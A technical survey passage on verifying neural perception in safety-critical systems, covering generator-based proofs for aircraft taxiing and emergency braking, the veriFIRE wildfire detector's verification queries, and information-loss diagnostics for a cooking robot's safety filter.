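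Frequent warnings are a practical problem. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), an on-off monitor at its strictest setting flagged about 33% of traffic-sign images, although the network misclassified only about 3%. A proof that relied on that monitor would not apply to the flagged images. A looser monitor would warn less often, but it would make the set $S$ larger and the proof harder. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan conclude that the field still lacks a rigorous way to design monitors.

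In the more recent *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, including Neider, propose stating properties over an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties instead of late-layer activations. The perception component would output this description with a written contract that lists the conditions under which it should be reliable, and would report "unknown" when those conditions fail. An engineer could then write "a car is in the next lane" directly, without training a characterizer. The perception network would still have to include the car in the description, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that information can be lost at that step too.

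## Aircraft taxiing and emergency braking with generated images

The Audi study had no formal description of what a road image looks like. Replacing the camera with an image generator, a program or trained network that a verifier can analyse, can provide one. The generator $g(s,z)$ takes the physical state $s$, such as the distance to an obstacle, and other conditions $z$, such as the lighting, and outputs an image. The perception network processes this image as if it came from the camera. Engineers only have to choose ranges for $s$ and $z$, and the verifier covers every image that $g$ can produce from them.

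A stand-in of this kind is a surrogate. It allows specifications to refer to positions and distances instead of pixels. For the composed map from state through image to representation, the separation property becomes

$$|t(s) - t(s')| \ge \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|E(g(s,z)) - E(g(s',z'))\| \ge \varepsilon$$

for all states $s, s'$ and all conditions $z, z'$ in the chosen ranges. The two conditions vary independently, so an obstacle 20 metres away at noon must stay distinguishable from one 30 metres away at dusk. The query also has few inputs. In the braking example below, two distances and two sun altitudes describe a pair of scenes that would take 6,144 numbers as pixels. A counterexample doesn't always count against the encoder, because the generator may have drawn the same image for both states.

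### Error bounds for generated images

No one appears to have verified separation in this two-copy form. The closest results are one-copy bounds on a network's error. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, drew an idealised road using exact camera geometry and bounded a network's error in estimating the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. The bound holds for every state that could produce a given image, so by the earlier one-copy argument, an error of at most $e$ rules out collisions between states whose true values differ by more than $2e$.

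Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used a learned generator to turn a car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to the marking into a 16-by-16-pixel image. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and used a solver to try to prove, for each cell, that the perception network's distance estimate was within 0.25 metres of the truth. In 208 hours of computation, the solver proved this for 55% of the cells, found counterexamples in 14% and reached no answer in 32%. When the generator could also draw gaps in the marking, the solver proved a looser limit of 0.5 metres for only 37% of cells.

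By the same argument, if two states are in proved cells of the first experiment and their distances differ by a metre, their estimates differ by at least 0.5 metres. The result does not cover pairs that include a state from the other 45% of cells.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) estimates fibers instead of proving that they are small. For each output of a driving system's perception module, a learned model predicts the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. This prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 previously unsafe simulated scenarios, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 violations to predicted sets that were not fully reliable. They learned the sets from data and did not prove them complete.

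### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from single images to a closed loop, in which each steering command changes the next image. A camera on the wing of a simulated Cessna films the runway as the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. A network takes an 8-by-16-pixel image and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. The controller then sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

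To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator took $p$, $\theta$ and two random numbers, called latents, which were meant to capture differences along the runway, such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. They then trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator, because the original was unsuitable for most verifiers.

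The verification divides all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering commands over every image the generator can produce for it. A program then lists the cells that the aircraft could occupy one step later and repeats the process. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width, with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

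### Why the braking verifier got stuck

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the method to a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Their GAN generates 32-by-32-pixel images from the distance to the vehicle and four latent variables. A perception network estimates the distance from the image, and a second network sets the brakes from that estimate and the car's true speed, 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a grid of 10,000 cells.

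Analysing one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, not even those with a large distance and almost no speed. A cell is 0.6 metres long, and a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 1.5 centimetres in one step. But if the car could cross into the next cell, the method had to treat it as possibly being anywhere in that cell, including the far end. After 99 such steps, or about five seconds, the analysis could no longer rule out a collision 59 metres away.

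Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several steps into one large network and rounding to cells less often. With three steps joined, they proved 2,669 cells safe, while simulations found unsafe runs in 3,463. The remaining 3,868, or 38% of the grid, were unresolved. Slowing the controller to 10 commands a second cut the unresolved share to 7.4%, because the car then moved further between roundings, but it also made the braking slightly worse.

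### A generator with the sun as an input

In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett changed both the generator and the verifier in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A GAN's latents have no direct physical meaning, so a range of latent values doesn't correspond to any stated range of conditions. Their generator for colour images of the braking scene has a single latent, the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees.

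The generator first turns the state into a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features. Three layers then double its resolution in turn, ending with eight feature maps at 32 by 32 pixels, and a final layer combines these into an image. The latent only enters near the end, through the formula

$$\text{FiLM}(h;z) = (1+\gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z),$$

which rescales and shifts each feature map $h$ by amounts that depend on $z$. The generator applies this once to the eight maps and once to the colour channels of the image. The state therefore determines where things are, and the sun mainly changes how strongly each pattern appears. Verifiers can bound every operation involved. The network has 28,591 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train on frames from the driving simulator CARLA.

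The researchers compared the generators on frames they had not used to train their own model. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference in pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) is 1 for identical images.

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | New model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
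| Taxiing | New model, largest | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | New model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | New model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is convincing because it favoured the simplified GAN, which came from a GAN trained on the test frames. The comparison on colour braking images is less fair to the GAN, because the new model received each frame's true sun altitude while the GAN ran with its latents fixed at the middle of their range. The GAN's training images are also unpublished, so they may have looked different from the test frames.

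### How much of the braking problem is solved

For each cell, the new procedure first searches for car crashes by simulating 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents. It rechecks any crash in higher-precision arithmetic. If it confirms a single crash, it labels the whole cell falsified, even if most states in the cell are safe.

If no crash is found, forward analysis bounds the car's motion step by step. The deceleration is $2.53 + 5.40u$ metres per second squared, where $u$ is the brake command between 0 and 1. Suppose the car is 30 to 30.6 metres away and moving at 12 to 12.3 metres per second, and the verifier has bounded $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 for every possible image. After 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 29.39 and 30 metres and the speed is between 11.71 and 12.07 metres per second. The analysis proves the cell safe if the upper bound on speed reaches 0 while the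 lower bound on distance is still positive.

These bounds widen over successive steps, partly because they combine the highest speed with the weakest braking. To counter this, the procedure splits cells and tightens the bounds, then joins steps, as Cai and colleagues did. If that also fails, backward analysis finds the states that could lead to a crash and checks that, at some intermediate step, the car cannot be in any of them.

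| Images and verifier | Proved safe | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new generator and verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

On the greyscale version, the new procedure settled every cell, proving 65% safe and falsifying 35%. It used the same GAN as the earlier verifier, so the gain came entirely from better verification. Backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, forward analysis 2,208, and splitting and tightening 551. Joining steps proved only three, and the researchers don't yet know why.

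On the colour version, the procedure settled 82% of the cells, proving 47% safe and falsifying 35%. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 were still waiting for analysis, so the method had failed on only three.

The greyscale run took 1,043 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier verifier had left open. The colour run had used 550 hours, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing it would take about 3,600 in total. They also replaced the benchmark's original perception network for colour images, which uses attention layers, with a smaller convolutional one. In a test limited to 10 hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more than twice as accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38.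 (The verifier computes its bounds in rounded arithmetic, and the researchers do not claim that the proofs account for every rounding error.)

### Would a blind controller pass?

A closed-loop safety proof implies that the representation carries enough information for this controller to do this task on the generated images. For some tasks, however, the camera cannot provide enough information.

In the braking task, the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared under full braking. Calculating from the published constants, a controller that ignored the camera and always braked fully would be safe throughout about 6,700 of the 10,000 cells. The camera-based controller is proved safe in 6,536. The specification only requires the car to stop before the obstacle, so stopping much too early counts as success. The 6,536 proofs therefore don't establish that any information about distance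 survives the encoder.

The taxiing result on reaching the centre line is much stronger evidence. If the representation contained no information about position, two aircraft starting with the same heading, one 8 metres left of the line and the other 8 metres right, would receive the same steering commands given the same latents. They would stay 16 metres apart, so they could not both end up near the centre. The proof therefore implies that some information about position survives in the generated images, although it gives no minimum distance $\varepsilon$ between representations.

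A better braking specification would also penalise stopping too early. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, require the car to stop within 3.5 metres of the obstacle. But their car starts 6 to 8 metres away, at 6 to 6.4 metres per second. With their standard brake settings, a constant deceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared meets the requirement from every start, again without a camera. No fixed braking plan would work if the car could start either 10 or 60 metres away at the same speed. A proof that covered both distances would show that the controller receives different representations in the two cases at some point.

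Failure to prove safety doesn't show that information is missing either. The earlier verifier could not prove 3,868 cells safe. The new one proved all but one of them safe with the same generator, perception network and controller, so the encoder had kept the information needed for safety in those cells.

Even a confirmed crash may have a cause other than the perception network. In about 3,300 of the 3,464 falsified greyscale cells, the car can start so close and so fast that even full braking would not stop it in time. Only the other 150 or so could become safe with a better controller or encoder. For those, engineers would still have to find out whether the distance estimate was wrong or the controller braked too gently despite a correct estimate.

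### Details the generator never draws

The proof covers only details that appear in the generated images. The colour braking model varies the sun but not the weather. It also has no input for pedestrians, so an encoder that erased every pedestrian could still pass all the checks.

A generator can also omit things that were in its training data. Katz and colleagues first trained a small GAN generator directly, and it seemed to produce only the stretches of runway between centre-line dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images with a dash. They detected the problem by using a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. They then chose the generator that imitated the larger GAN.

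How much a proof covers also depends on the range of latents. Katz and colleagues cut theirs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges, and they report little loss of coverage. The greyscale braking benchmark uses a much narrower range. Its four latents follow a standard normal distribution in the published design, but the proofs cover only values within ±0.01. Four random draws have about a four in a billion chance of all falling in that range, so the complete greyscale result may cover little more than one image per distance.

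An image can have a low average error even when it lacks a small detail that the task depends on. Suppose a distant car fills four of an image's 1,024 pixels, and the generator omits it, so those pixels are off by 0.5. That omission alone would give an RMSE of only 0.03, compared with 0.118 for the best colour model. All the braking frames also come from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

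### Generators without latents, and exact geometry

Geng and colleagues remove the latents, so each state produces exactly one image. Their training loss gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action and penalizes differences between the controller's actions on the generated and real images. In four simulated tasks, the generated images were closer to the real ones than a GAN's, and the verifier's bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Within 800 seconds, the verifier settled 92% of the starting states for a cartpole and 44% for a braking car with variable brake strength.

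Using one image per state narrows the bounds, but the proof then cannot cover changes in lighting at a fixed distance. Fitting the generator to a particular controller also makes it less suitable for testing what information an encoder keeps. If the controller's output does not depend on an object, training does little to make the generator draw that object accurately. This may matter little when checking whether this controller is safe, but it could hide the loss of information that another controller would need.

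Simple scenes do not require a trained image generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut an image into parts, such as a cart and its pole, and describe how each part moves or rotates with the state. They then compute guaranteed bounds on every pixel and combine the parts into one image. For 100-by-100-pixel colour images, computing the bounds took about 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a cartpole and 26 for a two-link arm. These bounds contain no error from a learned generator, but the method needs a scene that divides neatly into parts with known movements, unlike a road with trees, shadows and traffic.

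*Abstract Rendering* (2025) describes a method for more realistic scenes made of up to 750,000 Gaussian splats (soft-edged coloured blobs). The method bounds all the images a camera could take as it moves through a continuous range of positions. A verifier would still have to carry those bounds through the perception network.

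## An airborne wildfire detector

The taxiing and braking proofs depend on a generator that produces an entire scene. A distant fire covers only a few pixels of an infrared image, so a verifier can use a real recording as the background and generate only the fire. The veriFIRE project, a collaboration between industry and academia, has done this for an airborne wildfire-detection system. In June 2026, it published the results of about 4,000 verification queries on one of the system's two neural networks.

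That network has 92,481 parameters and scores how likely a small crop of the image is to show a fire. Its input is two infrared frames of 25 by 25 pixels each, or 1,250 numbers. Three convolutional layers reduce these to 64 numbers, which two fully connected layers turn into one score. The 64 numbers can serve as the representation. If $E$ is the convolutional layers and $H$ is the fully connected layers, the score is $f(x) = H(E(x))$.

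### Two requirements for a fire

The researchers add an artificial fire signal, called the target, to a recorded background. The monotonicity property requires a stronger target to score at least as high as the same target does at its baseline intensity. The blur property requires the score to stay at or above an alarm threshold for every allowed combination of the target's position, blur and intensity.

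Both are physically parameterized specifications, meaning that the verifier varies physical quantities, like the sun's altitude in the braking images. Physical units don't guarantee a useful range, however. In one competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, an indoor camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Putting a small network in front of the detector

Extra layers in front of the detector turn a few parameters into pixels, as with the image generators. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) used such layers to check image classifiers with existing verifiers.

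For monotonicity, one linear layer is enough. Let $b_i$ be a recorded background and $\tilde t_i$ its target pattern, which is zero in the first frame because the researchers add the target only to the second. The layer multiplies the target by a number $s$ and adds the background:

$$L_i(s) = b_i + s\,\tilde t_i, \qquad f_i(s) = f(L_i(s)), \qquad 1 \le s \le 2.$$

The property is $f_i(s) \ge f_i(1)$ for every $s$ in the range. The right side is a known constant, as in a local robustness query, so one copy of the network is enough. The verifier searches over one input instead of 1,250 for an $s$ with $f_i(s) < f_i(1)$.

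An invented detector with one pixel per frame shows how this can fail. Suppose both background pixels equal 1 and the target adds $s$ to the second. The detector computes the difference $d$ between the frames, which is $s$, and outputs

$$\max(0, d) - 3\max(0, d - 1.5).$$

The score is 1 at the baseline and rises to 1.5 at $s = 1.5$. It then falls to 1 at $s = 1.75$ and 0.5 at $s = 2$, so any $s$ above 1.75 is a counterexample. If the range stopped at 1.75, the property would hold even though the score falls between $s = 1.5$ and $s = 1.75$.

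The project's first paper, *veriFIRE* (2022), used a stricter definition that compared any two intensities. Checking that version directly takes two copies of the detector, one for each intensity. The weaker version is still useful because, when it holds, a fire that sets off the alarm at baseline intensity also sets it off at any intensity up to double. Collins Aerospace contributed similar properties to the annual verification competition, for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. According to Ladner and colleagues, these properties start from a given data point and shift it by 5% to 20%.

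Comparing with a baseline makes the two sides equal at $s = 1$, so a rounding error there could look like a violation. Engineers could avoid this by allowing a small drop, such as 0.001.

### A network that imitates the sensor's blur

An infrared sensor spreads a point of heat over neighbouring pixels. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for this spread, $\psi(x, y, \sigma)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the offsets of the target's position and $\sigma$ is a blur parameter that depends on how the sensor was made. The researchers multiplied $\psi$ by an intensity $I$. Because $\psi$ contains nonlinear operations that current verifiers handle poorly, they trained a small network $B$ to approximate the product. $B$ has 18,521 parameters and turns $p = (x, y, \sigma, I)$ into a patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

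A fixed linear layer then adds the patch to the centre of the second frame. Writing $P$ for the matrix that puts the 25 values in the right places, the combined network is

$$g_i(p) = f\big(b_i + P\,B(p)\big),$$

and the property is $g_i(p) \ge \tau$ for every $p$ in a four-dimensional box, where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. The verifier searches the box for a fire that scores below $\tau$. The offsets $x$ and $y$ range from −0.5 to 0.5, presumably in pixels. The ranges for $\sigma$ and $I$ are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how faint or how blurred a fire the proofs cover.

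### Does the fire reach the output?

A detector that gave every image the same above-threshold score would pass every query of both kinds. Passing therefore doesn't show that the encoder retains information about fires unless the detector also raises no alarm when there is no fire.

Suppose the verifier has proved the blur property for background $b_i$, and some background $b_j$ without a target scores below the threshold. For every allowed fire $p$ on $b_i$,

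$$g_i(p) - f(b_j) \;\ge\; \tau - f(b_j) \;>\; 0.$$

By the earlier one-copy argument, the fire and the empty background must then have different representations. If the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between representations, they are at least $(\tau - f(b_j))/K$ apart. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, an empty-background score of 0.1 and $K = 2$, the distance is at least 0.2. This is a limited separation property, with the presence of a fire as the task variable. Checking it takes one run of the detector for each empty background. The backgrounds $b_i$ and $b_j$ can be different.

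The argument doesn't show that the whole representation is sufficient for other tasks. All the fires could share one representation without violating the blur property, and a later component then couldn't rank them by intensity.

Monotonicity is harder to interpret, because it can be proved even for an encoder that ignores intensity. A counterexample is an intensity that scores lower than the baseline. It proves that the change moves the score in the wrong direction, but also that the encoder distinguishes the two intensities, since identical representations would get the same score.

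### What the verifier found

The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on both properties:

| | Monotonicity | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters searched | 1 | 4 |
| Hardware per query | One CPU | One graphics processor |
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Refuted | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timed out | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 seconds | 8,014 seconds |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 seconds | 44 seconds |

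Every monotonicity query finished within five minutes. Each blur query had a four-hour limit, and proofs took an average of about 2 hours and 14 minutes.

The published account gives the number of blur queries as both 1,698 and 2,011. The outcomes add up to 2,011. The reported average of 2,188 seconds per blur query also fits that total, but only if timeouts count as zero seconds. If each timeout counts as four hours, the average is about 11,100 seconds, and the whole experiment used roughly 6,200 hours of GPU time. The monotonicity queries needed about 126 hours on CPUs.

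A drop in score from 0.99 to 0.98 violates the monotonicity property just as a drop from 0.6 to 0.1 does, but the alarm may still sound after the smaller drop. The 877 refuted cases are therefore not a count of missed fires. The 212 blur counterexamples are more serious because in each one an allowed fire scores below the threshold.

The timeouts are hard to interpret. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average and proofs took hours, so many of the properties that timed out may be true but need more time to prove. But failing to find a counterexample isn't evidence of safety. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding.

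### Why four parameters were harder than one

A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the input range into pieces and analyzing each piece separately. If each piece must be a hundredth of the range wide, one parameter requires 100 pieces and four require 100 million. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason many verifiers split on individual ReLUs instead.

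The number of linear pieces in the network also grows with the number of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many regions a ReLU network typically divides its input space into. For $N$ neurons and $n$ inputs, their estimate is about

$$\frac{N^n}{n!}.$$

With 1,000 neurons, the estimate is 1,000 regions for one input and about 42 billion for four. They proved a bound of this form for networks with random weights, under some assumptions, and found that the number of regions stayed close to the estimate during training. A verifier does not have to check every region, but with four inputs, far more regions could contain a violation.

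The number of parameters may be only part of the explanation. The monotonicity layer is linear, so it adds no error to the bounds, but the blur network has 256 hidden neurons that can loosen the bounds before they reach the detector. Estornell and colleagues note that passing bounds through an image transformation in front of a network often makes them too loose to be useful.

Blur itself is not necessarily hard to verify. In Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, the blur has one parameter $z$, which runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for the fully blurred one. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights change linearly with $z$. For an image $X$, the result is

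$$X_z = X * A\,z + X * B_0,$$

where $*$ applies a grid of weights across the image, $B_0$ leaves the image unchanged and $A$ is the difference between full blur and no blur. The whole family of blurred images therefore fits into one linear layer, as in the monotonicity query.

They tested this on a ResNet18 image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, more than 120 times as many as the fire detector. With a 30-minute limit, no query on 50 images timed out at any blur setting. For averaging over 3 by 3 pixels, at strengths up to the maximum, the verifier proved that 32 images keep their label and refuted this for the other 18. For 9 by 9 pixels, it proved this for 10 images and refuted it for 40. An older method, which lets each pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood, proved it for none of the 50 images, even at the smallest size.

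The detector's size is therefore unlikely to explain most of the timeouts. However, Brückner and Lomuscio's queries differ from veriFIRE's in several ways, and veriFIRE's two properties also differ from each other in several ways. Varying only one of the four blur parameters would show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of parameters and how much from the blur network.

### Backgrounds, crops and the learned blur

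Each proof covers one recorded background. The fire may vary, but every other pixel keeps its recorded value, so the proof doesn't cover an image with even slight sensor noise in those pixels. If the 2,011 backgrounds were an independent random sample of what the aircraft will see, monotonicity would hold for between about 54% and 59% of new backgrounds, with 95% confidence. Crops from the same flight can resemble each other, which would make that range too narrow.

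The missing noise could matter. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* tested blur combined with independent changes to each pixel on 14,340 problems, and found substantially more counterexamples in networks that earlier methods had rated as highly robust.

The proofs also leave out the first network in the system, and a fire that this network misses never reaches the verified one. The blur queries assume that the target lies within half a pixel of its expected position at the centre of the crop. If the first network places the crop two pixels off, the proof does not apply.

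A third gap is the learned blur model. The researchers compared $B$ with the manufacturer's formula on training and validation samples, and argue that the error is negligible because it was below the sensor's noise floor. But the samples can miss the settings where $B$ is worst, and an error smaller than the noise can still push a score below the threshold if the proof left little margin. With a verified limit $e$ on the error, engineers could account for it by letting each of the 25 patch pixels vary by up to $e$, although this would raise the number of inputs from 4 to 29. The researchers plan to develop a way to verify the blur network, but the proof would still depend on the manufacturer's formula being right.

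### From counterexamples to retraining

The researchers examine each counterexample to find which background textures or target settings cause the failure, then use this to choose additional training data and retrain the detector. When the verifier times out, they mainly change the query, for example by adjusting the parameter ranges or the verifier's settings. They have not yet reported how many failures retraining removes.

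An engineer could also use a blur counterexample to find which part of the network needs repair, by comparing paired images as would have suited the Audi network. The engineer can run $E$ on the counterexample and on the same background without a fire. If the two lists of 64 numbers are nearly identical, retraining only the last two layers won't restore the missing information about the fire.

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proofs no longer apply and verification has to start again. One round of blur queries takes roughly 6,200 hours of GPU time, which is a lot for a network of this size, and the researchers note that industrial models are often larger.

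## A cooking robot whose camera cannot see temperature

Unlike the wildfire detector's infrared sensor, a colour camera does not register heat, so a robot that watches a pan through one may be unable to tell that the contents are about to burn, however good its encoder is. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* examines this problem on a real robot arm. It shows how a missing measurement affects a safety filter and how engineers might detect the loss of information, though it contains no formal proofs.

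### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax get hotter than 72°C. The normal controller leaves the pan where it is, so the safety filter has to lift it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used the latent safety filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, who had designed it for failures that a camera can see, such as spilled sweets. One version received only colour images, and the other also received infrared images. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with infrared, but failed in 17 of 20 with colour alone.

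This is an estimation gap, meaning that the current observations do not reveal whether the robot is violating a safety constraint. Wax often looks melted by the time it overheats, so the colour images provide some evidence, but pans at safe and unsafe temperatures can look the same. Pans that look the same share a fiber, and a certificate like those for the cartpole would have to treat that whole fiber as unsafe.

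In a prediction gap, the robot can see a failure once it happens but cannot reliably predict it. In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. The camera can detect spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full, which a touch sensor on the gripper helps indicate. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. The model with touch made that mistake once.

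The problem barely showed in overall accuracy. On recorded data, the camera-only model predicted 98.2% of outcomes correctly, and the model with touch predicted 98.5%. But when the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

### Why the robot left the pan on the hotplate

Kim and colleagues reproduced the wax failure in a simulation. A vehicle heats up inside a hot disc, but its colour image shows the damage only after it leaves. The filter with infrared steers the vehicle out before it overheats. The colour-only filter stops the vehicle inside the disc, because it has learned to avoid visible signs of overheating rather than overheating itself, and those signs never appear while the vehicle stays there.

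For the real pan, the researchers trained a third world model. It received only colour images, but during training it also had to reconstruct the matching infrared images. The table converts the infrared brightness the researchers reported to temperature, assuming a linear scale from 57 to 77°C.

| World model | Pan lifted | Wax temperature when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 of 20 | 69 ± 6°C |
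| Colour, trained to reconstruct infrared | 20 of 20 | 67 ± 4°C |
| Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 71 ± 1.5°C |

The first two filters used the same camera, so its inability to see temperature cannot fully explain the 17 failures. On average, the colour-only filter intervened below the limit, but its fallback action usually left the pan on the hotplate. Training with infrared seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan reduces the risk. The researchers could not determine whether the improvement came from a better representation or from better predictions of the effects of actions.

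As in the braking task, a robot without sensors could get a perfect score, here by lifting the pan at the start of every trial. The timing of the lift is more informative than the score, because only the robot whose filter had infrared consistently waited until the wax was close to the limit.

### Caution as a substitute for touch

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues kept the world models and changed the predicted spill probability at which the robot stops pouring. They chose this threshold by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to limit the rate of future ones. They set it to the sixth-lowest probability predicted for 50 recorded spills. Those 50 values divide the range of probabilities into 51 intervals, and the prediction for a new spill under the same conditions is equally likely to fall into any of them. The chance that it falls below the threshold, so that the robot goes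 ahead and spills, is 6/51, or about 12%.

The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Each then controlled the robot in 50 new trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| Sensors | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both versions spilled at close to the intended rate. But the camera-only robot refused 82% of the harmless movements with an empty bottle, and the difference between its two pouring rates is small enough to be due to chance. Calibration limited the spills but did not enable the robot to tell a full bottle from an empty one.

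### A lower bound from a probe

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and its current label $Y$, which is "safe" or "unsafe". They train a linear probe that reads the representation $Z$ and outputs a probability $Q(y \mid Z)$ for each label. Its cross-entropy is

$$C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 Q(Y \mid Z)\big] = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P \,\|\, Q)\big].$$

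Here $P$ is the true probability of each label given $Z$. The divergence $D$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Hence $C \ge H(Y \mid Z)$, and together with the data-processing inequality this gives

$$I(Y;X) \;\ge\; I(Y;Z) \;=\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) \;\ge\; H(Y) - C.$$

Dividing the last expression by $H(Y)$ gives a normalised score. The score is 1 for a probe that always predicts the correct label with certainty and 0 for one whose prediction is always the overall frequency of each label.

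| Task and sensor | Normalised information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

The colour camera's accuracy of 0.870 on wax is misleading because most images show safe outcomes. In the researchers' prediction tests, about 10% of wax outcomes were unsafe. At that rate, a probe that ignored the image and always gave a 10% chance of overheating would be right 90% of the time, but its normalised score would be 0. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, also reveals the problem, because guessing scores 0.5.

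*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) shows that accuracy and information are only loosely related. When a probe with two possible answers is wrong, it has given the true label a probability below 1/2, so its loss on that example is at least one bit. An accuracy of $a$ therefore limits the information estimate to $H(Y) - (1-a)$ bits. There is no useful lower limit, because the loss from a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. If 10% of images are unsafe, $H(Y)$ is 0.469 bits, and a probe with an accuracy of 0.870 could have any normalised score up to 0.72.

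The camera scores 0.962 on rice because the label records whether rice has already spilled, which the camera can see. It still predicts spills poorly. An information threshold covers only the task variable the engineer chose, and for this robot the relevant variable is whether the next movement will cause a spill.

### Sensor, encoder or probe?

A low score does not show where the information went. The cross-entropy adds the probe's own loss to the sensor and encoder losses defined earlier:

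$$C = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{sensor}} + \underbrace{I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z)}_{\text{encoder}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P \,\|\, Q)\big]}_{\text{probe}}.$$

A score of 0.221 means these losses add up to 77.9% of the original uncertainty about the label. The test measures only the total, so any one of them could account for nearly all of it. For wax, most of the loss probably occurs at the sensor, because a colour camera does not measure temperature. But the score would be the same if the camera had recorded a clear sign of overheating and the encoder had erased it.

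The score also depends on more than the sensor. The encoder trained to reconstruct infrared scored 0.15 on colour images from the same camera. The sensor lost the same information as before, so the difference from 0.221 must come from the encoder, the probe or sampling error. In the vehicle simulation, infrared alone scored 0.909 and infrared with colour scored 0.903, although adding a sensor cannot reduce the true information.

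Sampling error could be large because the wax estimates came from 40 recordings, with only four used for the final evaluation. The lower bound holds for the expected cross-entropy, which an average over four recordings can overestimate or underestimate.

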